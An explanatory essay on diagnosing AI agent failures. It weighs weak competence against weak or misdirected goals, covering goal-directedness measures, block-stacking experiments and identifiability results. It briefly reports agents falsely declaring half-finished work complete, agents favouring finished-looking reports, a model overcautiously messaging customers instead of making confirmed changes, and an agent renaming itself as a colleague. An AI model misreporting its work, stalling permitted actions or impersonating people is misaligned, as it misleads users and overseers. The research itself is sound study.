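# What Different Kinds of AI Agent Failure Reveal About an Agent's Goals

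## Three explanations for an agent's failure

An AI agent is a language model or other trained system that works on a task by acting in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, then reads the result and uses it to choose the next action. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and decides when the loop ends. A run is one complete attempt at a task, which many papers call a "trajectory". Agents write programs, search for information and do office work, and they fail at all of these in recognisable ways. They repeat the same steps, stop with the work half done, forget the request, pursue something irrelevant, or work on the wrong part of the problem.

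Someone who watches an agent drop a task may conclude that it never had a goal, that it had one but lacked the skill to achieve it, or that it was pursuing something else all along. It is harder than it seems to tell which of these explanations the failure supports.

A user asks an agent to build a program that converts expense records from one format to another, and to write a test for each of its twenty functions. The agent writes the program and ten tests, reports that the work is complete, and stops.

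The agent may have failed because of weak competence, meaning that it was pursuing the given goal (the objective stated in its instructions) but lacked a skill, a memory or a correct belief that it needed. The instruction, including the number twenty, may no longer have been in the text that the model can read at one time. The agent may also have miscounted, or been unable to work out how to test a function that calls an outside service.

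Another explanation is that the goal was weak. The agent could have written the other ten tests and noticed that they were missing, but it didn't apply those abilities to the job. An unstable goal is similar, except that the agent's objective changes or lapses during the task. The agent might spend the first hour working towards a fully tested program, then the second trying to wrap things up.

The remaining possibility is a misdirected goal, where the agent steadily and capably pursues something other than the goal it was given. Training may have favoured short runs, or reports that look finished, and ten tests with a confident summary serve either aim well. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out that developers may have tuned their models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which can conflict directly with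 doing a fiddly task precisely. They compare this to animals, which always trade off their goals against saving energy. A misdirected goal can be hard to distinguish from weak motivation, since "the agent did not care enough about the tests" and "the agent cared about brevity" can describe the same behaviour. The two can be told apart only if the agent goes out of its way to be brief, for instance by deleting tests that already work.

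All of this assumes that the agent is at fault, and it may not be. The harness may have cut the run off, or the user may have written "make sure it's tested", which could reasonably be read as asking for ten tests. Such problems are common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 public failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one coordinating agent directs several specialists. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset's human annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs. Some of those agents may well have made mistakes earlier in the run, but they did not produce the answer that was marked wrong.

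A garbled instruction can be even more misleading. Wang and colleagues examined 59 runs from another system, CaptainAgent, and in a fifth of them the problem began when a managing agent gave its team a wrong or garbled version of the task. A team that competently answers the wrong question looks just like a team with a misdirected goal, so someone has to read the message it received to tell the two apart.

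### The five failure types

A failure type is the visible pattern of a failure, whatever its cause. Published lists of them vary in length and wording. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use ten categories, several of which correspond closely to the five types that matter most for questions about goals:

- Looping: the agent repeats earlier steps without justification. Bi and colleagues call this a step loop.
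- Stopping too early: the agent ends the run before it has completed the task, which is their "premature termination".
- Losing track of the objective: the agent's later actions no longer serve the given goal, often because it overlooks something that is still there in its history. Their term for the oversight is "context miss".
- Being pulled away by distractions: the agent acts on material that has no bearing on the task. Their "wrong context" covers this, along with the use of invalid or misleading material.
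- Persistently pursuing the wrong subgoal: the agent puts sustained and often skilful work into an intermediate aim that does not serve the task. No category of theirs fits exactly. The nearest is "instruction unfollowing", which covers any departure from the instructions.

None of these labels identifies a cause. When Wang and colleagues traced failed runs back to their origins, they found that of the 33 runs with repeated steps, 17 began with a bad decision, 7 with an invented fact or result, and 6 with a misread or dropped observation. The origins of runs that ended too early varied even more. A language model did the tracing, following a written protocol, and the study reports no check of its records against human annotators. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the origins vary too widely for that to change the conclusion. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents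 More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes by a much finer scheme and separates new mistakes from the effects of earlier ones, which is very important when looking for causes.

Real runs also mix the types. Wang and colleagues retell one public log from a simulated software company. An agent has to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent is logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renames its own account "Alex Turner". It then sends the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For 81 turns it reports that it is still waiting, and the run ends before it has copied anything.

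The log fits three explanations of the agent's failure. The first is weak competence. The agent may have believed that it had asked Alex Turner, and a person with that belief would wait too. But two observations in the log contained evidence of the mix-up and the agent never went back to them, as one would expect if very little was driving it towards the repository. One could even argue that it had swapped the task for an easier one, producing a message to somebody called Alex Turner, and had succeeded at it.

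### Why people disagree about what failure means

The choice between these explanations matters to a larger dispute about advanced AI. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that systems will pursue the wrong goal with great skill. Some people take agents' blunders as a sign that these systems don't have goals in the relevant sense. Others attribute the blunders to a temporary lack of skill.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, made the classic case for the no-goal reading in a March 2023 blog post. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that when language models do something unexpected, there is almost never a clear rival goal behind it. The behaviour is poorly conceived, and it changes with small details of the prompt's wording, the method for sampling the model's output, or the random seed. This is good evidence against a rival goal, because an agent that had one should keep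 pursuing it when somebody rewords the request. The observation predates most of today's agents, but Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defended a version of it in 2026 with experiments on newer models. Anthropic found that failures on long tasks are mostly inconsistent from one attempt to the next. It suggested that future AI accidents may look like industrial accidents, giving the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

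Inconsistent behavior, however, is an imperfect sign that an agent lacks a goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical reply, notes that a rock would count as extremely coherent, as would a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. The converse problem is at least as serious for anyone diagnosing a failure. An agent that has a firm goal but no idea how to reach it will guess, and its guesses will vary, so it can look as if it has no goal.

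The growing length of tasks that models can complete supports the lack-of-skill explanation. Wang and colleagues cite *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which rates each task by how long it takes a person. It found that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If agents do as they are told on short tasks, and the length they can manage keeps growing, it is natural to see each failure as the point where skill ran out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism. Models become more likely to err once their own earlier errors are in the text in front of them, so small errors lead to more errors over a long run. Making the model bigger does not fix this by itself, but letting it reason before it acts reduces the effect and extends the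 length of task it can carry out. This would explain the improvement without any change in the agent's goal. But extra reasoning is also extra effort, so someone who thinks the agent's goal is weak would also predict roughly this improvement.

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, rejected the choice between these explanations in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (November 2023), arguing that failing at long tasks and lacking wants are "two sides of the same coin". He used "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, to mean that a system keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles come up. Long tasks are full of obstacles, so a system that finishes them must have a good deal of this persistence. If that is right, today's failures are evidence of weak goals, but they are not reassuring, because the goals will get stronger as the skill grows. Paul Christiano,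 who pioneered methods for training AI on human feedback, replied that a system may be very good at working out which action leads to X without being attached to X, and would pursue Y just as well if asked. Its persistence would then come from the request, and success at long tasks would reveal little about what the system pursues when nobody has asked for anything.

Christiano's objection succeeds, at least against the stronger reading of Soares, but it doesn't show how often real agents behave like the obliging system he describes.

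The dispute rests on a distinction between performance, which is how well an agent does at a task, and goal-directedness, which Everitt and colleagues define as the agent's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Suppose an agent with poor measuring skills is told to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of unknown height. It will probably choose the wrong blocks, but if it does its best with the skill it has, it is still fully goal-directed. A highly skilled agent may build a taller tower while hardly trying. The formula for goal-directedness therefore compares what an agent achieves with what its measured abilities would allow. Inferring goals directly from performance confuses being bad at something with not pursuing it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this their first complaint about purely behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and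 Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, since an agent may fail every time because the task is too hard for it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) starts from a standard thought experiment in which a mouse wanders a maze that contains cheese, and an observer infers from its path whether it wants the cheese. In the extreme case, a stone takes the mouse's place. The stone cannot move, so it would behave the same whether or not it craved cheese. An agent that faces a task far beyond its abilities is in the same position, so its failure is no evidence about what it was trying to do.

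### When a failure counts as evidence

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an engineer looks at the half-tested program and thinks weak competence and a weak goal are equally plausible, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that an agent with either weakness would stop early in 30% of such runs. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, so the odds don't change. The same would be true if both figures were one in a thousand. An agent renaming itself "Alex Turner" is very strange, but if that act is equally unlikely under every explanation, it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

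Now the engineer starts a fresh run with the same program and asks only for the ten missing tests. The agent writes all ten correctly. Suppose an agent with a weak goal would do this 80% of the time, because it has the ability and the request now leaves it little else to do, while an agent with weak competence would do it 20% of the time. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the weak goal, a probability of 80%. But an agent with a misdirected goal, such as finishing quickly, might also write the ten tests 80% of the time when they are the whole job. The ratio between a weak goal and a misdirected one would then be 1 again, and the engineer would need a different experiment to tell them apart.

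The percentages here are invented, and real ones are hard to find. One approach is to create failures whose cause is already known. Bi and colleagues do something like this by injecting faults into successful runs, so they know which step went wrong and how. A weak goal is harder to inject this precisely, though telling the agent in its prompt that its answer does not matter comes close.

An investigator can also easily count the same evidence many times. The 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner count as little more than a single observation, because once the agent believed it had already sent its question, each turn of waiting followed almost automatically from the one before. Multiplying the ratios for successive observations is sound only when each new observation could have come out differently, given the explanation and everything seen so far. The same caution applies to combining several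 tests on one run.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Even if an engineer knew what the agent would do in every possible situation, that would not be enough to determine which explanation of its failure is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved it for the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. They split an agent into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π = p(R), which is the full list of what the agent does in each situation. An observer sees only π and wants to recover p and R.

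In the expense program, ten tests are still missing when the agent stops instead of writing the next one. The three agents below all make this decision, each for a different reason.

| Agent | Reward for stopping | Reward for writing the next test | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent planner with reward R | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | stops |
| Perfectly bad planner with reward −R | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | stops |
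| Fixed habit with no goal | 0 | 0 | ignores the rewards | stops |

An agent that stops without writing the test could be a competent planner with a misdirected goal, which wants to stop and does. It could also be a perfectly bad planner, the extreme case of weak competence, which wants to write the test but chooses the opposite. Or it could be acting out of habit, with no goal at all. All three behave the same way here, so the behaviour doesn't show which explanation is correct.

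The trick extends to runs of any length. A reward function can assign 1 to whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A competent planner with that reward reproduces the whole policy. So does a planner that chooses the worst option under the negative of that reward, and so does one that returns the same policy whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. More data cannot help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in experiments nobody has run.

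The paper's surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Describing any of the three odd agents takes only a few more lines than describing the policy itself, so in any reasonable programming language they are among the simplest explanations available. If some sensible account of the agent exists, the same account with the signs of both the planner and the reward flipped is about equally simple. A believable account, with realistic biases and lapses, is probably more complicated than any of the three, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and label it a conjecture. The paper concerns human preferences, but the construction works for any policy, including a language model's.

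A perfectly bad planner seems implausible because always picking the worst action takes as much skill as always picking the best, and nobody would have much reason to build such an agent. But that judgement depends on knowledge about how agents get built, which the agent's behaviour does not contain. This is roughly the paper's conclusion. People can infer each other's aims because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a normal mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think inference can resume once an observer supplies some.

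When the engineer follows up by asking for the ten missing tests on their own, the agent's response is just more behaviour, which cannot by itself show which explanation is right. It helps only if the engineer also assumes that the agent tried on the short job and had the same skill available in the long one. These assumptions are plausible, but either can be wrong in particular cases.

### What a watcher can still infer

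Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, grant the observer much more and still find hard limits. They assume that the agent always takes the action it expects to work best, and that the observer can see the score the agent is trying to raise. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effect of each available decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer cannot see the rest of the agent's picture of the world.

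Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can observe. In the original data, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors then give everyone a second drug that holds blood pressure at one particular level. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models the system might have learned, both of which reproduce the original data perfectly. The first predicts that, with the second drug, treatment 1 will succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. The second predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. A system with the first model would therefore choose treatment 1 and a system with the second would choose treatment 0, even though both have the same goal and have behaved identically so far. The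 models can fit the same data and still disagree because three of the five types never had that blood pressure in the original data, so the data don't show how the treatments would work for them at that level.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in advance for a known change of this sort. Broadly, it helps if the new condition was already common in the old data. If the observer knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

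Long tasks are this sort of new environment. An agent may write every test in a hundred small projects, then stop writing them halfway through a large one. Its goal may be unchanged, and it may have a mistaken belief about large projects, such as that another tool fills in the remaining tests. We can't tell from the small projects whether it holds such a belief, because the question never came up in them. So a clean record on short tasks is weak evidence that a failure on a long one comes from a change of goal.

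Additional information makes some inference possible again. Observing the agent in more than one environment tightens the bounds, and so does data on what the new environment looks like. Knowing the causal structure also helps, for instance knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

The observer may also be wrong about which score the agent pursues. During training, an agent may have picked up a proxy that usually goes along with the measured score but isn't the same thing. Bellot and colleagues ask how much worse than treatment 0 the medical system could consider treatment 1. If the observer knows the system's score, the difference is at most 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If the observer assumes only that success by the measured score means success by the proxy at least 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.64. With no assumption about the proxy, it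 is 1, so the data are useless. This is a problem for anyone who suspects a misdirected goal, because they doubt the link between what developers reward and what the agent pursues.

Experiments reveal more about an agent's goals than observation alone. Arghal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Amin and Singh in which an observer who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. This requires the agent to see everything relevant, maximise its reward perfectly, and carry its behaviour over flawlessly to every new environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions, and the agents' record of looping and forgetting is consistent with that doubt. Engineers can still use the method by changing one thing at a time (the length of the project, the wording of the request, the harness's time limit), because the explanations may predict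 different results.

An investigator can also examine the agent's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls against Bob, who has been betting confidently. If she wants his money, she has judged from her cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has judged from his manner that he will probably win. The same call fits two opposite goals, but someone who could read her reasoning would see whether her estimate came from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she thinks her chance of winning is high or low. Arghal and colleagues try something similar by reading an agent's map of its surroundings, and its next few planned moves, from the model's internal activity. A failure that matches a wrong internal map is much stronger evidence of weak competence than the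 failure alone. As Armstrong and Mindermann saw, this method works only if the investigator is right about what the internal quantities represent, and a variable labelled "probability of winning" might be tracking something else.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this yields an objective measurement, because a goal can always be described more finely or more coarsely. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Likewise, a user's request might give an agent the goal of writing twenty tests, producing a program that works, or satisfying the user. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. They are right that no experiment will pick out the one true description, but a diagnosis only needs rival descriptions that predict different actions in a situation the engineer can observe. For example, an engineer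 can distinguish "wants twenty tests" from "wants a working program" by giving the agent a function so simple that it obviously works and seeing whether the agent still writes a test for it.

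## Comparing what an agent does with what it can do

If the agent writes the ten missing tests correctly when the engineer asks for them as a separate job, it evidently had the skill. Everitt and colleagues developed a way to measure this kind of gap. They test each skill a task requires separately, predict how well the agent would do on the whole task if it fully used those skills, and compare that prediction with its actual performance. Performance far below the prediction suggests that the agent's goal is weak.

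### The formula

Written compactly, Everitt and colleagues' definition of an agent's goal-directedness, GD, is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)}{V^*(c) - V(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes each action in each situation, and $V(\pi)$ is the average total score per run with this policy. The baseline policy $\pi_0$ picks actions at random, so $V(\pi_0)$ is the average score of random play. The variable $c$ is the agent's level of skill at what the task requires, and $V^*(c)$ is the best average score that any policy with that level of skill achieves.

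The top of the fraction is therefore how far the agent beats random play, and the bottom is how far it would beat random play if it used its skills fully. A result of 1 means the agent used its skills fully, 0 means it did no better than random play, and a negative value means it did worse. A value above 1 means the experimenters misjudged the agent's skills.

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. An agent that knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm, but this one misjudges heights slightly, so the best it can average is 17 cm. It actually averages 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

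A second agent's towers also average 16 cm, but unlike the first agent, it is so bad at estimating heights that it could not do any better. Its goal-directedness is therefore (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1.

Everitt and colleagues use a simulation to predict how tall a tower the agent would build if it fully used its skills. They first have the agent estimate the height of a single block many times, and they record its errors. They then take the true heights from a tower-building run, add a randomly drawn error to each, and work out which two blocks would look tallest. If the true heights are 9.6, 9.3 and 8.9 cm and the errors are −0.6, +0.1 and +0.3, the agent would see 9.0, 9.4 and 9.2. It would pick the second and third blocks and get a tower of 18.2 cm instead of 18.9. The prediction is the average tower height over 10,000 such draws.

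### The block-stacking experiments

In the experiments, the agent could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm and the average of five readings by about 0.36 cm. The instructions mentioned the noise and said that repeated measurements would help.

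Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. They ran each task and each skill test with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. The four main tasks combined the skills in different ways.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Skills to test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
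| Cognitive Effort | Use the exact heights to split the blocks into two towers, with the shorter one as tall as possible | Listing possible splits, calculating tower heights, picking the best split |
| Plan and Execute | Choose a split and then build it | The three above, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose a split and build it | All five |

In tasks that involved building the two towers, the environment replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt to 20% of its status updates.

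Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were small enough that they could have been due to chance. On Plan and Execute, both made mistakes but did about as well as their separate skills predicted, so they scored very high on goal-directedness. The GPT-4 models built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower.

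Much of the shortfall came from how the models measured the blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task, and which larger task it was made little difference. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and remarked that it should probably take several readings of each. It then built its towers without taking more readings, and they were not the best available.

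Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, saw that two were clearly taller, and took six more readings of those two. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. An agent whose only task is to report one block's height can't take this shortcut. The formula doesn't penalize an agent for taking fewer readings because it scores only the towers, so the measurement counts are best treated as a clue to where the shortfall arose.

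The experiments also leave out some of the failures that matter most here. Everitt and colleagues dropped any run that the model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones. An agent that drifted off task or kept repeating the same steps until it reached the limit therefore didn't lower its model's score.

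### Is it just the longer context?

Language models often perform worse as their input gets longer, and a model building a tower has a longer input than one estimating a single height. This difference could cause the whole shortfall without any lack of effort.

To check whether conversation length was the explanation, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the tower. By that point the conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task. The models still generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length is not the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions, including the Combined task with four or more blocks. The check did not cover the GPT or Claude models.

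The check also changed more than the length. It made each measurement an explicit request with its own end point, whereas an agent left to build a tower has to decide for itself how accurate its estimates need to be. *CaRT* (2025), a study of when agents should stop gathering information, treats that decision as a separate skill that models can learn through training. An agent without this skill would measure well when asked and badly when left alone, and the check can't distinguish that weak competence from a weak goal.

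### Trying again, and going round in circles

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all four tasks use the same small blocks world, and a model that is generally bad at combining skills would also rank low on all of them.

They looked for the same order in two tests of persistence, which psychologists often use to measure motivation in people. In the first, the agent had to stack 15 blocks in one tower. The tower fell partway through, and the agent received a message that strong winds were making construction very difficult and that it could stop or start over. In one run, a version of GPT-4 reasoned that the job might not be feasible after its tower fell at five blocks, and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, but the model wrote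 that it was determined to finish and stacked all 15 on its second attempt. Ranking the models by the average height they reached gave the same order as ranking them by goal-directedness on the main tasks, except among the Gemini models.

GPT-4's stated reason for stopping is a problem for this test. If GPT-4 mistakenly believed that the wind would knock down every tower, stopping was the right decision given that belief, and the failure points to weak competence. The message also presented stopping as acceptable.

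Persistence can also be misleading, because an agent may keep going out of commitment to its goal or because it hasn't noticed that it should stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that reasoning models kept attempting problems far beyond their ability and almost never admitted that they couldn't solve them, even when the instructions encouraged them to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did a task in which its current goal could become worse than the alternatives. It changed goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

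The second persistence test counted how many readings a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Each extra reading improves the estimate less than the one before, so continuing to measure seems to indicate a stronger goal of accuracy. But some models, especially the weaker ones, would look extremely motivated on this test because they got stuck repeating the measurement command. Text that already contains many repetitions makes another one more likely.

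Everitt and colleagues therefore reported medians. If five runs take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 80 readings, the mean is 20 and the median is 5. With medians, the order of the models matched their goal-directedness except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With means, the pattern was much weaker. The median only reduces the effect of a few very long runs, and doesn't show whether an agent in an ordinary run took its fifth reading by decision or out of habit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate the two.

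Loops may also have affected the main results. The comparison between measuring alone and measuring as part of a larger task used averages, so a few loops in the standalone test would exaggerate the drop. Loops could also lower a model's measured goal-directedness, because a model that takes 60 readings by accident gets a very accurate estimate, which raises the skill level that the simulation assumes it will use. Loops are unlikely to explain the results for the stronger models, which rarely got stuck.

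### Telling an agent to care

If an agent does less than it can because it lacks motivation, encouragement should help. Everitt and colleagues tested this only with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. In some runs they added "really go for it" to the instructions, and in others they said that the answer doesn't matter and asked why bother. The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, most clearly with five blocks, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its skills allowed.

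In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry on a much wider range of tasks. They put ten motivational messages in front of requests to five older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Messages that called the task futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and quality, as judged by another language model. Threats, encouragement and promises of money had mixed effects. Where they helped, they tended to increase visible effort more than the quality of the result.

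The harm from discouraging prompts is weaker evidence about motivation than it seems. Nahum and colleagues' futility message told the model that there was "no point in trying hard". A model that then did less may have been following instructions, in which case the prompt changed the given goal instead of weakening the model's attachment to it. The failure of encouragement to get these models to use their unused skill is more informative, because one would expect it if the obstacle were something other than motivation, such as trouble fitting the skills together.

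### When the parts work and the whole doesn't

The method assumes that an agent can work out how the subtasks combine. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always knew the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before choosing among them. On three of the tasks, some models needed a hint that their first guess at an arrangement might not be the best.

An agent with the right plan may still be unable to carry out its parts together, however. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an extreme example. Models got 88% to 100% of the answers right when they applied two digit-manipulation skills in separate calls, but 0.9% to 6.4% when they had to apply both in a single call. Combinations with operations that the models had met in training usually worked. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, also warn that testing skills separately can overstate how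 well a model will do on a full problem. They tested six small models on arithmetic and mathematics questions, supplying the answers to the early steps one at a time to find the combination of steps that a model couldn't manage.

The best test of this assumption is in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which studied "System One" models. These models pick an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. In one experiment, the model saw a history of events and an ordered list of four rules, and had to apply the first rule whose condition held. When asked separately whether each condition held, a hosted model called JEV answered almost perfectly. It also chose the right action every time when it received only the facts and the rules. But when it had to extract the facts from the history and apply the rules in the same pass, it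 chose the right action only 79% of the time.

JEV had nine actions to choose from, so random choice would be right 11% of the time. Li and colleagues wrote code that applied the rules to JEV's own factual answers. The code was right 99.6% of the time, which is a natural estimate of how accurate JEV would be if it fully used its skills. Everitt and colleagues' formula then gives (0.791 − 0.111) / (0.996 − 0.111), or about 0.77. Taken at face value, this score would indicate a somewhat weak goal, but JEV makes one pass over the text whether the question is easy or hard, and it can't stop early or skip a measurement. Adding its own factual answers to the history raised its accuracy to 97%, without any appeal to its motivation.

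This is a serious objection to treating every shortfall as a lack of effort, but it applies less to models that reason before they act. In the same experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons first, was right 93% of the time from the history, and in most of its errors it had also misread at least one of the facts. The block-stacking models fall in between, since they could write out their thoughts before each action but were not dedicated reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some dedicated reasoning models but gave up on them because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

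A model's own statement that it knows better doesn't settle the matter either. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that a model worked out the best choice in 89% of its written rationales but often failed to act on them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model walked into a wall in a simple grid world, although it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. Walking into a wall earns no reward in the task and saves no effort. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should take more readings could reflect the same kind of gap between reasoning and action, even though it looks like an admission of laziness.

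Li and colleagues offer a useful check on whether a set of subtasks can support a diagnosis. If the subtasks have the same correct answers in several situations, but no single action is right in all of those situations, then an agent could answer every subtask correctly and still not know what to do. The two-block tower passes this check, because the heights determine the best pair. Many real tasks probably don't. On a broad sample of situations from household simulations, customer service, web browsing and coding, giving the models correct answers to the factual questions improved their choices by at most about 7 percentage points, with two exceptions. On the household tasks, telling JEV the next subgoal helped by 16 points. JEV lacked a sense of what to do next, which none of the factual questions had tested.

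### Effort in the small tasks, and rival aims

Another assumption is that an agent needs less motivation for a subtask than for the whole task. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would have scored as fully goal-directed or context length would have explained the drop in performance. But trouble combining skills could explain the drop equally well, so the drop alone can't confirm the assumption.

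The assumption matters because the skill tests measure effort as well as skill. In one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings, although there was no limit on how many it could take. Fifty readings of an 8 cm block would reduce the typical error from 0.36 cm to 0.11 cm. The simulation treats the accuracy of five readings as the limit of the model's ability, but that accuracy depends partly on the model's choice to stop there. An agent that took one careless reading per block in every task, large or small, would score 1 for goal-directedness. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent is doing its best, though a low score is some evidence of unused ability.

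Users can often set how much newer models reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings can raise overall accuracy, but that models at those settings often fail on tasks they solved at lower ones. Anyone who compares a model's performance on a subtask with its performance on the whole task therefore needs to use the same setting for both, and can't assume that the highest setting shows the most the model can do.

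The formula also measures only how well the agent pursues the goal it was given. If training has taught a model to be brief, as Everitt and colleagues suggest it may have, the model will take too few readings and its score will fall, just as it would if the model didn't care about the goal. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave long, detailed answers when the prompt asked for detail, but by default often skipped parts of a request. This shows that the models had the ability, but not whether they lacked interest in the missing parts or were aiming for a short answer.

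GPT-6.1 provides a clearer example of a rival aim. In Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, the right next step was sometimes to make a change, typically one the customer had just confirmed. GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer instead in 16.7% of these cases, compared with 2.8% to 7.0% for four other strong models. It did better than those four when a reply was the right step. A general leaning towards caution explains both results, while a lack of interest in the task explains only the first.

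Block-stacking experiments could test in a similar way whether the agent aims to be brief. Suppose the measuring command returned ten readings by default, and the agent had to change a setting to get only one. An agent indifferent to brevity would have no reason to change the setting, so changing it would be a sign that the agent wants to be brief.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on Everitt and colleagues' measure. The two best models already scored close to 1 in early 2025, so a useful test of today's models would probably require harder tasks.

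*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) is the closest recent experiment on noisy measurement. It asked five models to find the best protein variant they could in a simulated laboratory, and allowed them 60 measurements. Each measurement had an error of 7.3% and could be used to test a new candidate or remeasure an old one. On a computer-generated version of the problem, simple scripted strategies used between 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats and found better candidates than any of the models.

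Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had the opposite fault to the block stackers. They spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. A desire for accuracy can't be the main reason, because they still repeated at least half of their measurements when Karim and Keon removed all the noise. Yet by the logic of the height-estimation test, they would be exceptionally motivated.

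Karim and Keon looked for the cause by giving these models one kind of help at a time. A running summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, which suggests that the models weren't losing track of their results. An explanation of how the candidates' scores worked did no better. A list of untried candidates, however, reduced the repeats in all three models. Their apparent obsession with checking came mostly from weak competence, since they had been running out of new ideas that seemed worth testing. On data from one real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign, respectively. With the list, their final choices came close to those of the basic scripted strategy.

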